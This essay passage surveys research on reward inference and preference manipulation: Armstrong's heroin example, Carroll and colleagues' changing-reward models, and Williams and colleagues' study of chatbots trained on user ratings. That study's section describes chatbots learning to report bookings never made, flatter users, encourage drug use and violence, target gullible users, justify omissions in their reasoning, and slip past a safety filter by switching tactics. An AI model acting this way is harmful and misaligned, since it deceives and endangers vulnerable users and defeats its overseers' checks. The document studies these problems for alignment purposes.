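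None of this settles the heroin case. The injected person may plan differently from the person left alone, so the assumption of a constant planner may fail. Assuming that people are close to optimal favours the rational planner, and therefore the twisted reward and the injection. Known rewards would help if the examples included people on heroin, but somebody would have to label what those people really want. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee likewise holds only if behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training.

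### How wrong can a human model be?

No human model will be perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small, deliberately chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they find that the three standard human models can be highly sensitive to a slightly wrong discount rate or to small changes in the observed behaviour. They recommend caution when using IRL to learn what people want.

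*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for small mistakes, where the demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward function near the true one. The learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own reward. The heroin case differs because the craving fits a reward function far from what the person wanted beforehand.

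*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) is a closer match. It studies a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice as evidence for the opposite of their true reward. The overridden planner describes a person who effectively has one option after the injection. An AI that thinks the person could still have chosen the feast will interpret the choice of heroin as a preference.

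Other work tries to model people in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers from people's actions what they tend to pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the AI can assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice eventually vanishes, it can learn which choice is best but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is. Knowing the best choice would not be enough in the feast-or-heroin model, where the AI already knows what the person will choose on each branch and needs to compare the branches.

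### Learning from what would have happened

In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not try to find the right planner. They illustrate it with an envelope containing a reward function. If people tell an agent to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence which function that is. If they tell it to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. But if they tell it to maximise what would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on, rewriting the contents no longer helps.

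To make this precise, the designer picks a default policy π₀. In each environment w, the agent uses the reward function that its original learning process ρ would have reached, on average, under that policy:

P(R | w, η) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, w) · P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's actual choices don't appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

In the grid world with the two parents, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer is the correct one. The table compares the ordinary and counterfactual agents, scoring both by the reward function she would name.

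| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| independent answers, even odds | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| same answer, even odds | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the counterfactual agent goes directly to the stethoscope because it knows what the mother would have said. When their answers are independent, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to score 5.2, but half the time the mother would have disagreed with him. Its score of 2.45 counts as a failure only because the designers chose her as the authority. If the default had been to visit the father, the ordinary agent would have been right to ask him.

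The same choice decides what happens in the heroin model. Suppose the riggable AI from earlier, which adopts whichever simple utility matches the person's final behaviour, is given the default "do not force heroin". The person would have avoided heroin under that default, so the AI adopts U(−) and does not force heroin, even though it knows about the craving. If the default were "force heroin", the AI would adopt U(++) and force heroin on the person.

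Armstrong's original AI is harder to fix. Once it knows both responses, it is certain of the compound utility U(++,−) whatever it does, and it would have been just as certain under the default policy. The counterfactual version therefore learns the same utility and still forces heroin on the person. To change its decision, the designer must also stop it from using its knowledge of the craving as evidence of what the person wants. Armstrong's corrected human model prevents this.

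The remedy therefore protects the person only if the designer has already decided which behaviour to trust. That decision is easy with heroin, where the designer can trust the person's refusal before the first dose. But if someone is disgusted by strawberries at first and would come to love them, a default of "do not offer any" would make the AI rely on the initial disgust and never suggest trying one.

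## Changing preferences and chatbots trained on user approval

In the heroin model, the person has one reward function throughout, and the AI accounts for their change of mind by making that function more complicated. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function itself change. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would be horrified.

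### A model in which the person changes

The standard model of an agent's task, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- Θ, a set of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
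- A, the AI's actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ.

Because T covers θ as well as s, the AI's actions can change the person along with the world. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

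Their main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In each of these two states, Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

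Developers usually train a system to maximise the sum of R(s, a, s′) over time, as if there were only one R. When the person changes, this formula leaves open whose evaluation counts, and the way developers collect their data settles the matter by default. A recommender system that counts clicks as they arrive scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. Over H steps it is

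U_RT = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), for t from 0 to H − 1

Over H steps, doing nothing throughout earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and the conspiracy theories earn 0. Over three, doing nothing earns 30 and the conspiracy theories earn 100, so the system converts Bob, who would have hated the idea. Nobody has to program this in, because Bob's reactions are part of the environment that the system learns to exploit.

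Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot change back after switching from one to the other. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the switch.

The result for Bob also depends on Taylor's missing constant, since subtracting 100 from both of influenced Bob's scores would make the system leave natural Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that real-time reward needs a common scale for the two Bobs. They also consider letting natural Bob report a bigger penalty when the system will run for longer. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

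One could instead add Bob's cognitive state to the state of the world and write a single reward function for both Bobs, much as Armstrong's compound utility covers both branches. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either brings back real-time reward or does not settle how to weigh one Bob against the other.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

The table compares eight objectives. Its third column gives the result for Bob if he starts in his natural state and the system runs for at least three steps.

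| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| real-time reward | the person at each moment | shows conspiracy theories |
| final reward | the person at the end | shows conspiracy theories |
| initial reward | the person at the start | nothing |
| natural shifts reward | the person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | nothing |
| privileged reward | one reward function the designer picks | depends on the pick |
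| myopic reward | the person now, looking one step ahead | nothing |
| constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | nothing |
| ParetoUD | every reward function the person could have | nothing |

Real-time and final reward let the AI change the standard used to score it. Final reward is more permissive because the objections of earlier selves don't count. Even with a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding information.

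Initial reward, natural shifts reward and privileged reward all use a standard that the AI cannot change. In Armstrong's terms they are uninfluenceable, and natural shifts reward is close to his counterfactual remedy with "do nothing" as the default policy. They can still lead the AI to change people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, an AI maximizing initial reward keeps him one, and pulls him back if he recovers by chance. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, where he comes to hate the life and scores it at −10 per step. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him.

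The last three objectives restrict the AI more directly. A myopic system cannot plan to benefit from a change in the user, but it will still serve clickbait, because clickbait brings immediate reward and loses the user's trust only later. Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence, and in most of the examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing.

ParetoUD allows influence as long as no version of the person loses by it. A policy π must satisfy

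EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total under R_θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. Bob is safe under this rule because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories.

The rule is also very cautious. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while tired, but once energised she is glad of it and would want it again. Carroll and colleagues give her case exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Any objective based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike, so an AI following it either converts Bob or leaves Diana on the couch. Armstrong's example of strawberries and heroin raises the same difficulty, but in Bob's and Diana's cases the AI already knows every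 reward function and how each action changes the person, so better inference would not help it choose.

### Chatbots that learn to earn a thumbs-up

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the same incentive in real language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

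- therapy, where users want support for a harmful habit;
- booking, where the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error message;
- advice, where users are unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoy it if they do;
- politics, where users reveal their opinions in the way they ask a question.

The chatbot behaved well at the start, apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it was reporting bookings it had never made, leaving out the dangers of what users were considering, agreeing with extreme political views, and encouraging drug use, violence and theft.

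One simulated user, Albaro, is a chef who promised his wife after an overdose that he would stay off heroin. A food critic is coming that evening, and he asks whether a small dose might help him get through it. The trained chatbot tells him it is "a great idea". Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, described a similar user, Pedro, who is addicted to methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job if he can't stay alert. The chatbot told him to take some. When the researchers had it reason before answering, it planned to leave out the negative consequences and described this as its duty as a therapist. Williams and colleagues found such self-justification much more often than open plans to exploit a user, even though they had never trained the model's written reasoning.

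### Two users in a hundred

Many people would not reward a therapist for recommending heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward support for harmful habits, and others, who reward sound advice. When only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to harm those users and treated the other 98% properly. According to the blog version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, changing the percentage of gameable users made almost no difference to how badly the chatbot treated them. The post suggests that their absolute number in the training data matters instead.

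The chatbot could use a short profile to tell users apart. Mateo, a restaurant owner, admits he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. If his profile describes him as willing to examine his anger, the chatbot offers to help him find its causes. If the profile describes him as easily led, the chatbot tells him to shout more often.

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the profiles did not mention gullibility. In one test with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles said that the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. In two tests without profiles, the users' opening messages differed subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely largely on their replies. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, compared with 20% with the others.

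### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm but did not end it. The blog version reports that in the therapy setting, the filter eventually blocked almost every conversation, but the chatbot still became extremely harmful. It attributes this to slightly bad replies that got past the filter with higher ratings than good ones, a difference from which the chatbot extrapolated.

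In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it told a film fan that a weekend of subtitles can be tiring. Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains after each fix and the next version of the behaviour is harder to spot.

Standard tests also missed the problem. On a toxicity benchmark, the original model scored 0.12 and the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored 0.10. On a test of whether a model changes its answers to please the user, the scores were 0.14 and 0.13. The therapy chatbot trained with extra safety data scored even better, at 0.04 and 0.06, although it still harmed users. Running the tests with a vulnerable user's profile attached would probably catch some of the harm, but the tester would need to know which profiles to try.

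### How close this comes to the heroin model

These chatbots pursued approval directly, without inferring what Albaro or Pedro wanted. They had no human model and no compound utility. They resemble Holtman's smiling example in this way. The experiment is good evidence for the incentive to influence people, but it does not test Armstrong's mechanism, in which the AI causes a craving and then misreads it as part of a fixed preference.

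Most of the users did not change either. Albaro, for example, was already tempted by heroin when the conversation began. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person's values. The advice setting comes closest to the heroin model, because the chatbot persuades a hesitant user to do something harmful and then gets better ratings from a user who enjoyed it. But the researchers wrote that enjoyment into the simulation, and they admit that this setting is somewhat unrealistic.

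### What chatbots do to real users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Williams and colleagues had already noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from platforms known to train on user feedback, though a handful of cases is too few to show that the training was the cause.

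Experiments with people give better evidence that chatbots can change what their users value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations could move people's moral values in a chosen direction, and that the change persisted. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to pick an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may fade. A company that trains its chatbot to encourage repeat use would profit from such a shift whether or not users would have wanted it beforehand.

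In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people used one of three chatbots as a thinking partner for up to ten minutes. The chatbots did not name any values or argue for a position. Compared with people who got AI output without a conversation, the chatbot users moved their stated priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The shift was short-lived, but it occurred with all three chatbots. Such shifts are a particular problem for an AI that learns people's values by talking to them, because the conversation can change the answers it is meant to collect.
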